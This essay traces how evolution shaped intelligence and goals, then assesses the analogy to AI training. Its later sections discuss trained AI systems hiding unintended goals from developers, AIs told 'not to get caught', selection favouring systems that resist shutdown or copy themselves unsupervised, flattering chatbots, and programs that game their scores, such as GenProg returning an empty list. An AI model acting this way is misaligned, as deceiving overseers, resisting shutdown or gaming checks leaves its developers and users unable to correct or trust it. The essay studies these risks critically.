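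Selection can also make animals worse at learning. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports that flies became worse at learning as they adapted to poor food. The New York Times (2014) described an experiment by Brian Hollis and Tadeusz Kawecki in which male flies became worse at learning after a few dozen generations of enforced monogamy, which removed competition for mates.

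Brains have shrunk outside the laboratory too. *Myotragus*, an extinct relative of goats, lived on Majorca without predators, and its brain was about half as big as that of relatives its size. The extinct human species *Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain about a third the size of ours. If it descended from *Homo erectus*, as many researchers think, its brain shrank by about half.

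Selection therefore doesn't favour intelligence wherever it can arise. It favours intelligence when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, but the same is true of every trait.

The long rise in the size of the largest brains does not prove a general drive towards intelligence, and most organisms do well without a brain. In *Full House* (1996), Stephen Jay Gould pointed out that life began about as simple as it could be, so lineages had plenty of room to become more complex but almost none to become simpler. Even if each lineage was equally likely to gain or lose complexity, the maximum complexity would tend to rise over time.

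### Convergence and contingency

Intelligence might still have been likely to arise somewhere, but Gould thought it wasn't. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he discussed the Burgess Shale, a Canadian deposit of half-billion-year-old fossils of soft-bodied animals, many of which seemed to belong to no living group. He saw no sign that the surviving groups had been better designed than those that died out. He argued that if we could replay the history of life from that point, different groups would probably survive and nothing like a human would appear.

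Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist whose work on these fossils Gould relied on, reached the opposite conclusion. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he argued that separate lineages repeatedly evolve similar solutions to similar problems (convergence), and that something like human intelligence was therefore close to inevitable. For example, New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs, and chimpanzees use stems to fish for termites. Octopuses solve puzzles, and some carry coconut shells to hide in. His last chapter is about theology, but even if he is right about convergence, it doesn't follow that anyone intended the result.

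Later research weakened Gould's argument by showing that many of the strangest Burgess animals were early relatives of living groups such as arthropods. Lenski's bacteria are evidence for both sides, since all 12 populations became better at using glucose but only one evolved the ability to use citrate. Gould and Conway Morris could both be partly right if *Homo sapiens* was a fluke but some intelligent species was likely.

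The animal examples count for more if the traits evolved independently. Two lineages evolved a trait independently if their last common ancestor lacked it and neither acquired it from the other. Chimpanzees and humans may both have inherited tool use from a shared ancestor, so we shouldn't count them as two origins. Crows are a better case, because the common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago and presumably made no tools. The common ancestor of humans and octopuses was probably a small worm that lived more than 550 million years ago.

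Crows, apes and octopuses evolved intelligence separately, but all from ancestors that already had nerve cells. Crows and apes also both inherited a vertebrate brain, so comparing them suggests only that such a brain can become intelligent more than once. Including octopuses suggests more broadly that intelligence can evolve repeatedly in animals with nerve cells. We can't infer from either comparison how likely nerve cells were to evolve in the first place.

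The answer also depends on how broadly we define intelligence. Tool use and problem solving have evolved many times, but only one species has built a radio telescope. Ernst Mayr thought high intelligence was improbable because it had evolved only once, whereas eyes were "not at all improbable" because they had evolved so often.

### Why our own case says so little

Intelligence evolved on the one inhabited planet we know, but this doesn't show that the odds were reasonably good. However low the odds were, any species that asks about them must have had intelligent ancestors. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

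Intelligence might evolve on one in ten planets with simple life, or on only one in a billion. If there are enough such planets, someone will exist in either case to ask whether intelligence was a goal of evolution, and everyone who asks will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet.

In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined what evolution's production of human intelligence implies about the difficulty of producing it. They showed that the answer depends on an unresolved dispute about how to reason from our own existence:

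- On the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were chosen at random from all the observers who actually exist. Both hypotheses then predict what we see, so our case tells us almost nothing about which is right.
- On the self-indication assumption, we should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. With the number of planets held fixed, this multiplies the odds in favour of the one-in-ten hypothesis by 100 million.

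Awkwardly, the self-indication assumption would let a philosopher become almost certain, without making any astronomical observations, that the universe is enormous.

Shulman and Bostrom thought evidence from other species could partly get around the selection effect. We were bound to find that intelligence evolved in our own lineage, but not that it also evolved in crows or octopuses. Those animals are therefore evidence about what happened after their lineages split from ours. They are much weaker evidence about the earlier steps, which we all share.

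### Hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used the timing of humans' appearance to consider how long intelligence would take to evolve, on average, if a planet had unlimited time. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) explains his reasoning, which compares the Earth's age, roughly 5 billion years, with the Sun's main lifetime of about 10 billion years.

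If intelligence usually took much less than 10 billion years to evolve, we should probably find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually took about 10 billion years, that would match the lifetime of a star like the Sun, which would be an odd coincidence because evolution and the burning of stars seem unrelated. Carter therefore concluded that intelligence usually takes much longer to evolve. On most planets the star would die first, and in the few cases where intelligence did evolve, it would tend to appear late in the star's life.

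He explained the delay by proposing that evolution had to pass through one or more "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than the time available. If a step takes T years on average, and T is very large, the chance that it has happened by time t is about t/T. The chance that *n* such steps have all happened in order is then proportional to t^*n*. On the planets where they all happen in time, the last one comes on average after *n*/(*n* + 1) of the available time:

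| Hard steps | Average share of the available time used |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 83% |

How hard each step is doesn't affect the average time it takes on planets where all the steps succeed. On those planets, a step expected to take a trillion years takes as long, on average, as one expected to take 100 billion.

Carter first proposed one or two hard steps, which fits a planet halfway through its star's life. Later models suggested that the brightening Sun will end complex life, or all life, in about 1.0 to 1.9 billion years, which would mean that 70% to 80% of the available time has already passed. This allows for more steps, and Carter revisited the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). But a single arrival time is weak evidence about the number of steps. With only one hard step, a quarter of successes would still come in the last quarter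 of the available time.

Mills and colleagues identify five popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, animals with many cells, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, and they are spaced fairly evenly, as Carter's model predicts. But Mills and colleagues argue that there may have been no hard steps.

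An evolutionary change that seems to have happened once may have happened several times, with the other lineages dying out. More than a billion years ago, a cell took in a photosynthetic bacterium and gave rise to algae and plants, including over 500,000 species of land plant. Biologists long treated this as a unique event, but the amoeba *Paulinella* acquired photosynthetic bacteria separately, about 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about them. The first lineage to evolve a trait can also stop others from evolving it by taking the available food and space. Our species may have done this to Neanderthals, though researchers disagree about why they disappeared.

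The environment could also have delayed our arrival, even if every biological step was easy. To live somewhere permanently, people need air with at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much only for the last 400 million years or so, about 9% of the Earth's history. Open fires need about 88% of today's level.

This is a good reply to Carter's claim that it was hard to see what could have delayed our evolution, but Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted his model. Their alternative requires the rise in oxygen to have been likely too, since otherwise that rise would itself be a geological hard step. It also doesn't clearly explain why oxygen should build up on roughly the same timescale as the Sun ages, although a coincidence within a factor of two isn't very surprising. We can't yet say whether intelligence was nearly inevitable or extremely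 unlikely.

### How organisms came to have goals

Agency, the capacity to act in pursuit of goals, raises a similar puzzle about how selection could produce goals when it has none of its own. The simplest cases need only feedback. The bacterium *E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a new random direction. It compares the concentration of food now with that of a few seconds ago and tumbles less often when the concentration is rising, so it drifts towards food without a map or a plan. This mechanism spread by selection because bacteria with it got more to eat.

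Mery (2003), in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, points out that inborn responses change only over generations, whereas learning lets an individual adjust within its lifetime. Learning is an advantage when conditions change quickly, but the animal needs some way to tell good results from bad ones. Mery's flies already disliked quinine before the experiment, probably because many bitter substances are poisonous. The dislike came from past selection, and each fly learned whether to associate it with orange or pineapple.

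Learning can also change the course of later genetic evolution. Kawecki's *Evolutionary ecology of learning* describes experiments in which learning sped up the evolution of flies' inborn behaviour in some circumstances and slowed it in others.

A learned response can still be only a habit. Okasha discusses two tests, proposed by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, for whether an animal is acting for a goal. In the first, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unpleasant. If the rat keeps pressing, it is acting from habit, but if it stops, its behaviour depended on wanting the food. The second test requires the rat to notice when a different action starts producing the food. Dickinson argues that rats pass both tests. Okasha thinks the second is too demanding, because an animal could act on something like beliefs and desires without understanding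 cause and effect.

Planning goes further, because the animal compares outcomes it hasn't yet experienced. Selection could favour each of these abilities for its immediate benefits, so the earlier ones need not have been preparation for planning, and bacteria have survived for more than three billion years without being able to plan.

### Genes that pull in different directions

An organism's genes don't necessarily promote the same outcome. The male fly that loses half its sperm and the ant that climbs to its death, both described earlier, lack what Okasha calls unity of purpose, which he says requires an organism's goals to be broadly consistent and its behaviour to further them.

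Such failures are fairly rare, partly because of the way sexual reproduction works. Each of the two copies of a gene normally has an equal chance of ending up in a sperm or egg, so the usual way for a gene to leave more copies is to help the organism have more offspring. But suppose a gene gets into 90% of the offspring while reducing their number by 30%. It then leaves 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 copies for every offspring the organism would otherwise have had, compared with 0.5 for a gene with the normal 50% chance. The gene will spread while it is rare, even though it harms the organism. Okasha notes that organisms have evolved various ways of suppressing such conflicts, and that these work so well that biologists can usually treat organisms as agents.

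Treating an organism as an agent with a single goal doesn't always work. In mice, the gene *Igf2* makes embryos grow, but in most tissues only the father's copy is active. In the early 1990s, Thomas DeChiara and colleagues found that pups with a broken copy from their father grew to about 60% of normal size, while those with a broken copy from their mother grew normally. David Haig's explanation is that a mother's later litters may have different fathers, so the current father's genes gain more than hers do when his pups take extra resources from her.

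Okasha also imagines a gene that makes a mother mouse kill any pups that lack it. The gene could spread, but we couldn't explain her behaviour by saying what she wanted, because she would be destroying her own offspring.

### A goal or a local optimum?

Human intelligence is better described as "a local optimum" than as "a goal", because a local optimum doesn't require anything to have represented intelligence in advance. Taken strictly, though, the description is almost certainly false of any actual person. A newborn has around 60 to 70 new mutations and many older variants that are slightly harmful. Reversing one of the harmful ones would give a fitter genotype, so the newborn's genotype isn't a local optimum.

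A looser and more plausible version is that, in the conditions our ancestors lived in, people slightly more or less intelligent than average would have had fewer descendants. Brain size roughly tripled in our lineage over about three million years, but it hasn't kept rising over the last 100,000. We would expect this if the disadvantages of a bigger brain had grown to equal the benefits. But growth could also have stopped because the right mutations didn't arise, or because conditions changed.

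The flies show why an untapped capacity for learning doesn't settle the matter. Wild flies had enough genetic variation to become much better learners within 15 generations, so they weren't at the limit of what was possible. But they may have been close to the best level of learning for their way of life, because better learners did worse in other ways. Kawecki suggests that such trade-offs are one reason flies haven't used up their potential for learning.

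Nobody can run this experiment on humans. The benefits of human intelligence also depend on how intelligent everyone else is, since people compete with, deceive and learn from one another. Selection could therefore have produced a stable level of intelligence that was not the best for anyone. We can say with some confidence that human intelligence is an adaptation whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks among our ancestors.

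## The argument from human evolution to the goals of trained AI

People who worry about artificial intelligence often point to human evolution as a warning. Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs using a huge number of adjustable values called weights. A learning algorithm, usually gradient descent, trains the network by nudging the weights again and again in whatever direction improves a score. The rule for calculating the score is the training objective. If the trained network's behaviour works towards some outcome, that outcome is its learned goal. The worry is that the two may differ, as they seem to have done in our own case:

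1. Natural selection shaped humans for inclusive fitness.
2. Humans do not pursue inclusive fitness as a goal.
3. Training an AI resembles natural selection in the relevant way.
4. So a trained AI need not pursue what its developers trained it on.

This conclusion is only that a mismatch can happen. Many people draw a much stronger one, that a trained AI very probably won't pursue its training objective. A doctor who sees one patient react badly to a drug learns that the drug can cause a reaction, but not how often it does. Human evolution is likewise a single case, so it supports the stronger conclusion only if AI training is similar enough to make the same result likely.

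### Sugar and contraception

The usual examples are sugar and contraception. Our ancestors' taste for sweetness spread because it led them to ripe fruit and honey, which gave them energy. People still have the taste, but they now satisfy it with far more sugar than is good for them, or with sucralose, which supplies almost no energy.

Sexual desire spread because it led to children, and contraception lets people act on it without having any. The United Nations estimated that women worldwide were having about 2.3 children each in 2024, down from about five in the 1960s. In South Korea the figure was 0.75, well below the 2.1 or so that a population needs to replace itself. The global fall is smaller than it looks, because for most of history perhaps half of all children died before adulthood, so five births might produce only two or three adults. But people in rich countries could raise many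 more children than they do, and mostly choose not to.

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides explained this kind of behaviour by describing organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". A person eating a sweet and the turtle crawling towards a hotel's lamps are both following tendencies that used to increase fitness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, popularised the idea in a series of posts in 2007. In one of them, *Thou Art Godshatter*, he argued that selection had a single criterion but left humans with many separate desires.

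The argument reached machine learning in a more careful form when Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, considered networks that are themselves optimisers. By an optimiser they mean a system that searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Not every trained network works this way. For one that does, they write the relationship between the training objective and the learned goal roughly like this:

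θ* = the θ that maximises E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = the π that maximises E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and π for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. O_base is the training objective, O_mesa is the learned goal, and E is an average over the situations in training. The first line contains the network's behaviour but not its goal, so two networks with different goals get the same score if they behave identically in training. Suppose developers reward a program for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. A program that seeks doors and one that seeks red things will do equally well in those mazes, but not in a maze with blue doors.

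Hubinger and colleagues also suggest why training might favour a stand-in for the objective over the objective itself. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. It is much simpler for the child to dislike pain. In a footnote, they call evolution an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but say that the comparison won't survive intense scrutiny.

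Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more confident in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training gives an AI preferences only loosely and unpredictably related to what its developers wanted, much as selection for organisms that got enough energy produced a taste for sucralose. This is the strong conclusion, and most of the objections below weaken it more than they weaken the weak one.

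### Did selection aim at fitness?

Critics of the first premise say that fitness measures how strongly selection favours something, and isn't itself what selection favours. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths has 36 pale ones, 48 intermediate and 16 dark, with a single gene controlling the colour. She breeds from all the pale moths, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones, which raises the pale variant's share of the gene pool from 60% to 67.5%. Each variant's fitness in this episode is the chance that a copy of it was in a moth that bred, which was 90% for the pale variant and 65% for the dark one. But the breeder was selecting for paleness, and it would be odd to say that she was selecting for fitness.

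Natural selection can change direction, as it did for the finches on Daphne Major when small seeds became plentiful, but an AI developer can keep the same criterion throughout training. If we describe evolution by the traits it favoured, humans seem to fit that description fairly well, since selection favoured people who were hungry, lustful, jealous and attached to their children, and people still are. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist argues similarly that if a farmer breeds cows for milk, and not for "fitness", then by the same standard nature bred humans to mate, hunt, find allies and avoid disease.

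Defenders of the premise reply that a process can favour different tactics at different times and still have a constant criterion. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, trained partly by playing against versions of itself. A trick that beat weak versions would have stopped working against stronger ones, but the program was learning to win throughout. The critics answer that a winning position in Go always has more territory than the opponent's, whereas selection can favour bacteria that make a toxin and later favour those that have stopped making it.

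The critics are right that selection has no standing target in the way a developer does. Even the claim that selection tends to increase inclusive fitness holds only under special conditions, as an earlier section explained. But the mismatch doesn't depend on such a target. The taste for sweetness spread because it brought in energy, and sucralose satisfies that taste without doing so. The first premise therefore doesn't need the claim that selection aims at fitness. It requires only that our desires spread because of their effects on reproduction, and that people can now have what they desire without those effects.

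This matters for AI because developers usually care about the effect too. A company that trains a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers wants the chatbot to be helpful, but training directly favours answers that raters liked, which may not be helpful.

### Have humans really abandoned fitness?

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, asked in 2024 whether people had really forsaken natural selection. One argument that they haven't is that the population has grown from a few million at the end of the last ice age to more than 8 billion. Also, if intelligence tended to make species lose interest in reproducing, we might expect archaeologists to have found traces of clever species that died out for that reason, and they haven't. Some writers therefore count humans as a success for evolution. They add that we should judge the species as a whole, because selection works by trying out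 many imperfect individuals.

But the second premise is about what people pursue, and we can't infer that from population growth. Farming and medicine spread largely because people wanted food and health. Population size is also a poor measure of what selection favours, since selection can spread a type that leaves everyone worse off, like the defectors in the earlier cooperation game.

A better objection is that most people want children. In a survey of Michigan adults that Jennifer Watling Neal and Zachary Neal published in 2022, only about 22% neither had children nor wanted any. People also limited family size long before modern contraception. Infanticide and deliberate neglect have been common in some societies, and foragers tend to have fewer children than farmers, whose children are more useful to them. Perhaps selection gave us minds that weigh children against other things according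 to circumstances, and they still do.

This is a fair description of human motivation, although infanticide is a bad substitute for contraception because it comes after a pregnancy that has already used a great deal of the mother's energy and put her life at risk. But a mind that weighs children against comfort, status and curiosity isn't pursuing fitness, even if doing so used to increase fitness.

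Sperm donation shows the difference between what natural selection favours and what people want. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered a man to stop donating after he had fathered at least 550 children. Many healthy men could have dozens of extra children this way with very little effort or expense, yet very few are interested. Critics say this is unsurprising because there were no sperm banks while our desires were evolving. That is a good explanation, but it also supports the premise that people don't have fitness as their goal, because someone who did would see the opportunity even if no ancestor had taken it.

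It is less clear that a stronger desire for children would have served our ancestors better. People who thought about little else might have neglected their friends, tools and surroundings, and had fewer surviving descendants. So selection may have produced close to the best available mix of desires, even though people with those desires were not pursuing fitness.

Humans care about something close to fitness, and a trained AI might likewise care about something close to human welfare. Some people argue that humans would be badly off under an AI that cared about their welfare roughly as much as a typical person cares about having as many descendants as possible, because a small difference in goals can have large effects once there are many new ways to act on them. Parents love their children, for example, but few would mind if a harmless treatment replaced the children's DNA with some other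 chemical. Even a writer who regards humans as a success for evolution has conceded that there would be a high risk of disaster if a single AI of this kind took over the world. He expects a better result if power is spread among many such AIs, because their other goals would conflict while their partial concern for humans would add up. This depends on the AIs' goals being wrong in different ways, which they might not be if developers trained them all in much the same way.

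### Genomes and networks

The third premise is the weakest. Selection changes how common different genomes are, but it doesn't adjust individual brains, which each have to grow and learn for themselves. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the same network that developers later use.

This undermines one common version of the story, in which evolution "trained" humans on the savannah and modern life "deployed" them somewhere unfamiliar. A woman in Seoul has been learning from the city since birth, so she and an ancestral forager are more like two networks that started with the same design and learned from different data than one network moved to a new setting. The objection is stronger for contraception than for sugar, because decisions about family size depend heavily on what people learn, whereas newborns already prefer sweet tastes.

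A genome also holds much less information than a brain. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA letters, which fit in less than a gigabyte, while the brain has something like 100 trillion connections between its cells. A genome can't specify each of those connections, let alone encode an abstract goal that every child will grow up to hold in any environment. Hubinger and colleagues themselves note that evolution selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly, whereas deep learning selects the weights directly. So the fact that selection didn't produce people who want to maximise fitness is weak evidence about what would happen if someone could adjust a brain directly.

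Ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive fitness, so selection couldn't have strengthened a desire for it. A network that has learned from a vast amount of human writing, however, may already represent kindness or honesty, and training could in principle connect that representation to its behaviour.

One reply is that our ancestors did have the concept of a grandchild. The number of surviving grandchildren is a good stand-in for fitness, and a person could plan for it, yet selection didn't make it most people's overriding aim. Having a concept is evidently not enough to make it a goal. There are several possible reasons why selection never made more of this one:

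- planning for grandchildren took more thought than following simpler desires;
- people weren't good enough at such long-range planning for it to pay;
- selection could only modify desires that were already there;
- no small genetic change would have strengthened this particular desire.

The first three could also affect a network, but the last is less likely to, because training can change any weight. So the reply shows that a network that represents the intended goal won't necessarily pursue it, but not that training is as likely to miss as evolution was.

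In *The Standard Analogy*, the optimist adds that training provides far more detailed feedback than natural selection does. Selection depends only on which organisms reproduce, and they can do so in many ways. Developers can show a network billions of examples of the output they want, which leaves much less room for unexpected solutions. The pessimist answers that developers then train the network with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earned a reward, and that this may produce a system that merely *seems* good to the people judging it.

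The optimist and the pessimist also disagree about selective breeding, which resembles AI training in that somebody chooses the criterion. The optimist cites loyal dogs, while the pessimist cites experiments in which insects selected for smaller populations ate larvae instead of breeding less. The pessimist also cites the problem of aggressive hens, which Muir avoided by selecting whole cages. These cases suggest that a careful choice of criterion can work and a careless one can fail badly. This is much less alarming than the strong conclusion, but developers would have to know which kind of choice they had made.

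Some people also argue from human history that an AI's abilities might suddenly increase while its good behaviour failed to keep up. Human abilities did grow extremely quickly by evolutionary standards. Critics of the comparison attribute this to culture, which let people keep what earlier generations had learned. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it will make about 1.2 billion in twenty years, roughly the time selection takes to act once on a generation. Before culture, nearly all of that learning disappeared when the person died. If culture preserved even one part in 10,000, knowledge could build up about 100,000 times faster than genetic change.

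That figure is only an illustration, because it treats one adjustment in a brain as equal in value to one generation of selection. But AI developers don't discard billions of steps of learning each time they take one step of their own, so they can't get a similar leap by preserving learning that was previously lost. An AI's abilities could still leap for other reasons, such as AI systems taking over the research that improves them, but we can learn little from human evolution about how that would go.

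A closer comparison might be between a person's innate rewards and the values that person grows up with. A child's brain and a neural network both learn through many small adjustments, partly by predicting what comes next and partly from reward. This comparison is also less discouraging, since children often come to care about people and principles as their parents hoped. However, children have innate social drives that nobody knows how to reproduce in a machine.

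### A critique from 2026

A critique posted online in 2026 accepts the weak conclusion but argues that people should stop using evolution to support anything more. It repeats several of the objections above and adds that evolution may have been a useful guide to AI in 2005, when there was little else to go on, but researchers can now study how trained networks behave in unfamiliar situations. Similarly, the average death toll of past wars is a reasonable guide to the toll of a particular war only until we learn who is fighting, where and with what weapons.

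It also objects to using evolution merely as a teaching aid. If the comparison isn't accurate enough to support the strong conclusion, people who think it clarifies that conclusion have only the illusion of understanding. The critique admits it has no better analogy, but says there may not be one, in which case people would have to learn directly how AI works.

It also argues that selection favours the spread of heritable traits, whatever carries them, rather than copies of a molecule. Filling each cell with spare copies of its DNA would take a body little energy, but it wouldn't produce more offspring. This point is correct, and it weakens the example of parents who wouldn't mind their children's DNA being replaced, since their traits would survive, but it doesn't affect the examples of sugar and contraception.

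Some people replied that the critique had mistaken an example for the argument. In their view, the basic argument is that many different networks can achieve the same score in training, so a good score alone isn't enough to predict how a network will behave when its circumstances change. This argument can be made without mentioning evolution, though human evolution is one piece of evidence for it, and perhaps the most familiar. Others replied that it doesn't matter whether evolution has goals, because gradient descent doesn't have any either.

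Both replies are sound, but they support only the weak conclusion, which the critique had accepted. The basic argument doesn't establish how often a network that scores well will have a goal its developers would dislike. Evolution can't settle that, for the reasons given under the third premise. Experiments on trained networks are a much better guide.

### Selection among AI systems

Whereas the argument so far treats evolution as a comparison for what training does to a network, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will themselves undergo selection, because people will keep and copy some of them and abandon others. This selection could cause trouble even if some developers gave their systems exactly the goals they intended, since less scrupulous developers might build systems that spread faster.

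He applies Lewontin's three conditions for selection to AI systems. The systems vary, because companies and armies want them for different purposes. Later systems resemble earlier ones, because developers modify old versions, reuse data and designs, and imitate their rivals. And some systems spread more widely than others. These conditions don't require DNA, and web browsers changed in a similar way when Internet Explorer lost its users and Microsoft moved to a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

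Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish systems, meaning systems that behave in ways that spread their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has all the first one's options and a few more, so it will sometimes earn more money, and other companies may copy it. As competition pushes people to hand over more decisions to AI, they will have less chance to correct the result. AI systems could also go through many generations during one human generation.

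Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs meet them too. Dogs vary, inherit their traits and leave different numbers of puppies, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient because breeders wanted them to be. Lewontin's conditions can be met whether or not anyone chooses which animals breed. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts with this broad notion of selection but draws conclusions that follow only for *blind* selection, which nobody directs.

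For them, an animal is domesticated if humans control its reproduction, so AI systems are domesticated as long as people decide which ones to develop, copy and release. Unlike with wild organisms, engineers can redesign an AI system in one large step, and a good idea can pass between unrelated systems, so there are no separate lines of descent for selection to improve gradually. But a domesticated system needn't be safe, since an army might deliberately select the most lethal one.

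An AI might work out what its developers were selecting for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would do this to protect itself only if it were already somewhat selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This answers Hendrycks if selection has to supply all of the selfishness. But if the weak conclusion is right, training could give a system an unintended goal before any selection among systems. The system might then hide that goal simply because developers would remove it if they found out. The argument for the weak conclusion is separate from Hendrycks's, but it could provide the starting point that his lacks.

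Competition might still produce dangerous systems without anyone choosing them. Boudry (2025), in a summary also called *The Selfish Machine*, replies that competitive industries can become safer over time. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust, and fear of radiation has pushed the nuclear power industry to adopt ever stricter safety measures. He also thinks even hostile governments have no use for an AI that might turn on them.

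These examples are encouraging, but they depend on people noticing the danger. Plane crashes are widely reported, and both regulators and customers respond to them. A customer can't easily tell whether an AI is honest or only looks honest, and Hendrycks points out that appearing useful can be enough to help a product spread. Companies also have less reason to avoid harms that fall on people who aren't their customers. Competition could therefore work against safety when buyers can't see the risks.

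The two sides agree that if AI systems began copying themselves without human supervision and competing for money and computing power, people would no longer control which ones spread, and selection could favour systems that resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich describe such systems as going feral, like domestic animals that escape and breed in the wild. They add that very intelligent systems might choose the features of their own successors, in which case selection would still be directed, but no longer by humans.

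## What a training objective shows about a network's goals

If a chatbot trained on people's ratings turns out to be a flatterer, people might say that its developers gave it the wrong goal, but that description runs three things together:

- what the designers intended, which was a helpful chatbot;
- the training objective, which was a high rating;
- the learned goal, if the chatbot has one, which may be to please the user.

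Designers can write an objective that doesn't capture what they want, and a network can score well on an objective without having that objective, or anything else, as a goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "goal misspecification" for when the stated goal is a poor stand-in for the intended one, and "goal misgeneralisation" for when a system draws the wrong general lesson from its training. Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at answering correctly.

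Even careful designers can mistake a means for an end. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. For example, a teacher who wants her pupils to understand algebra may reward finished homework and find that many of them copy it.

### Evolution with a written score

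In an evolutionary algorithm, unlike in natural selection, a person writes the rule for what is favoured. This rule, called a fitness function, gives each candidate a score that determines which candidates reproduce. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers whose programs surprised them. In many of these stories, the score was high but the result disappointed the researcher.

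In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. He wanted them to walk or crawl, and he scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The early creatures were tall and rigid and fell over, which moved them quickly enough to score well. Some added a somersault. Sims prevented this by letting each creature settle before he began measuring.

GenProg is a program that repairs faulty software by mutating it and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave it a sorting program that sometimes put numbers in the wrong order. Their tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that passed by always returning an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.

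In both cases the objective differed from the intention, but it is hard to find a learned goal in either, since a tall block that topples isn't trying to fall. We also can't estimate from these stories how often such a mismatch occurs, because Lehman and colleagues had asked for surprises. They do think it is probably the most common way that digital evolution surprises people.

### One step of gradient descent

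Gradient descent follows a written score too, usually a loss, which is lower when the network's outputs are better. If θ stands for all the network's weights and L(θ) for the loss, each step is

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

The gradient, ∇L(θ), lists how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases. The learning rate, η, scales the step, and the minus sign points it toward lower loss. Developers normally estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples.

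A very small network is enough to show this working. Suppose it steers a figure along a corridor using two inputs: the distance to a coin (c) and the distance to the end of the corridor (e), with distances to the left counting as negative. Its output is the distance to move right:

output = w₁c + w₂e

The right answer is c, and the loss is the squared error. In training the coin is always at the end of the corridor, so c and e are equal. For a coin one step away, the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². If both weights start at 0, the loss is 1 and its slope with respect to each weight is −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises both weights to 0.2 and lowers the loss to 0.36. The second raises them to 0.32 and lowers the loss to 0.13. With further steps, both weights approach 0.5, where the loss is 0.

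The process resembles an adaptive walk in some ways:

| | Adaptive walk | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The genotype that nearly everyone in a population has | The weights of one network |
| Possible steps | One mutation at a time, arising at random | Small changes to all the weights at once |
| What determines the step | Which organisms leave more offspring | The calculated slope of the loss |
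| Can a step make things worse? | No, by definition | Yes, if the step is too long or the batch is unrepresentative |
| Where it stops | At a genotype fitter than all its neighbours | Where the slope is zero |

Gradient descent has a large advantage over natural selection because it uses a calculated slope. A population has to wait for a useful mutation to arise and survive while it is still rare, whereas one calculation shows which way to move every weight in a network, even if there are billions. But the slope describes only the effect of small changes to the weights, so gradient descent has no more information than selection does about a better solution far away.

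### From bad minima to connected ones

A point where the slope is zero isn't necessarily a good solution. For years many researchers expected gradient descent to get stuck in bad local minima, the equivalent of low peaks on a fitness landscape.

In 2014 Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued that saddle points were a bigger problem than local minima in large networks. A saddle point is flat, like the top of a mountain pass, but the loss still falls in some directions. Their reasoning resembles Fisher's reply to Wright about peaks. At a minimum the loss has to rise in every direction, and if each of 100 directions had an independent even chance of going up, only about one flat point in 10^30 would be a minimum. The directions in a real network aren't independent, but in small networks Dauphin and colleagues found that the loss did fall in more directions from flat points where it was higher. Gradient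 descent can slow down a lot near a saddle point, but it usually gets past.

Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir proved in 2018 that some small two-layer networks have bad minima, but in their experiments a few extra units made gradient descent much less likely to end up in one. In the same year, two groups found that they could draw a curve from one trained network to another along which the loss stayed low, so the low points that separate training runs reach aren't isolated basins. Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues showed in 2022 that a straight line is sometimes enough, if one first renumbers the units of one network to match the other's. In 2025 Alexander Theus and colleagues extended this to small GPT-2-style language models by allowing more kinds of rearrangement.

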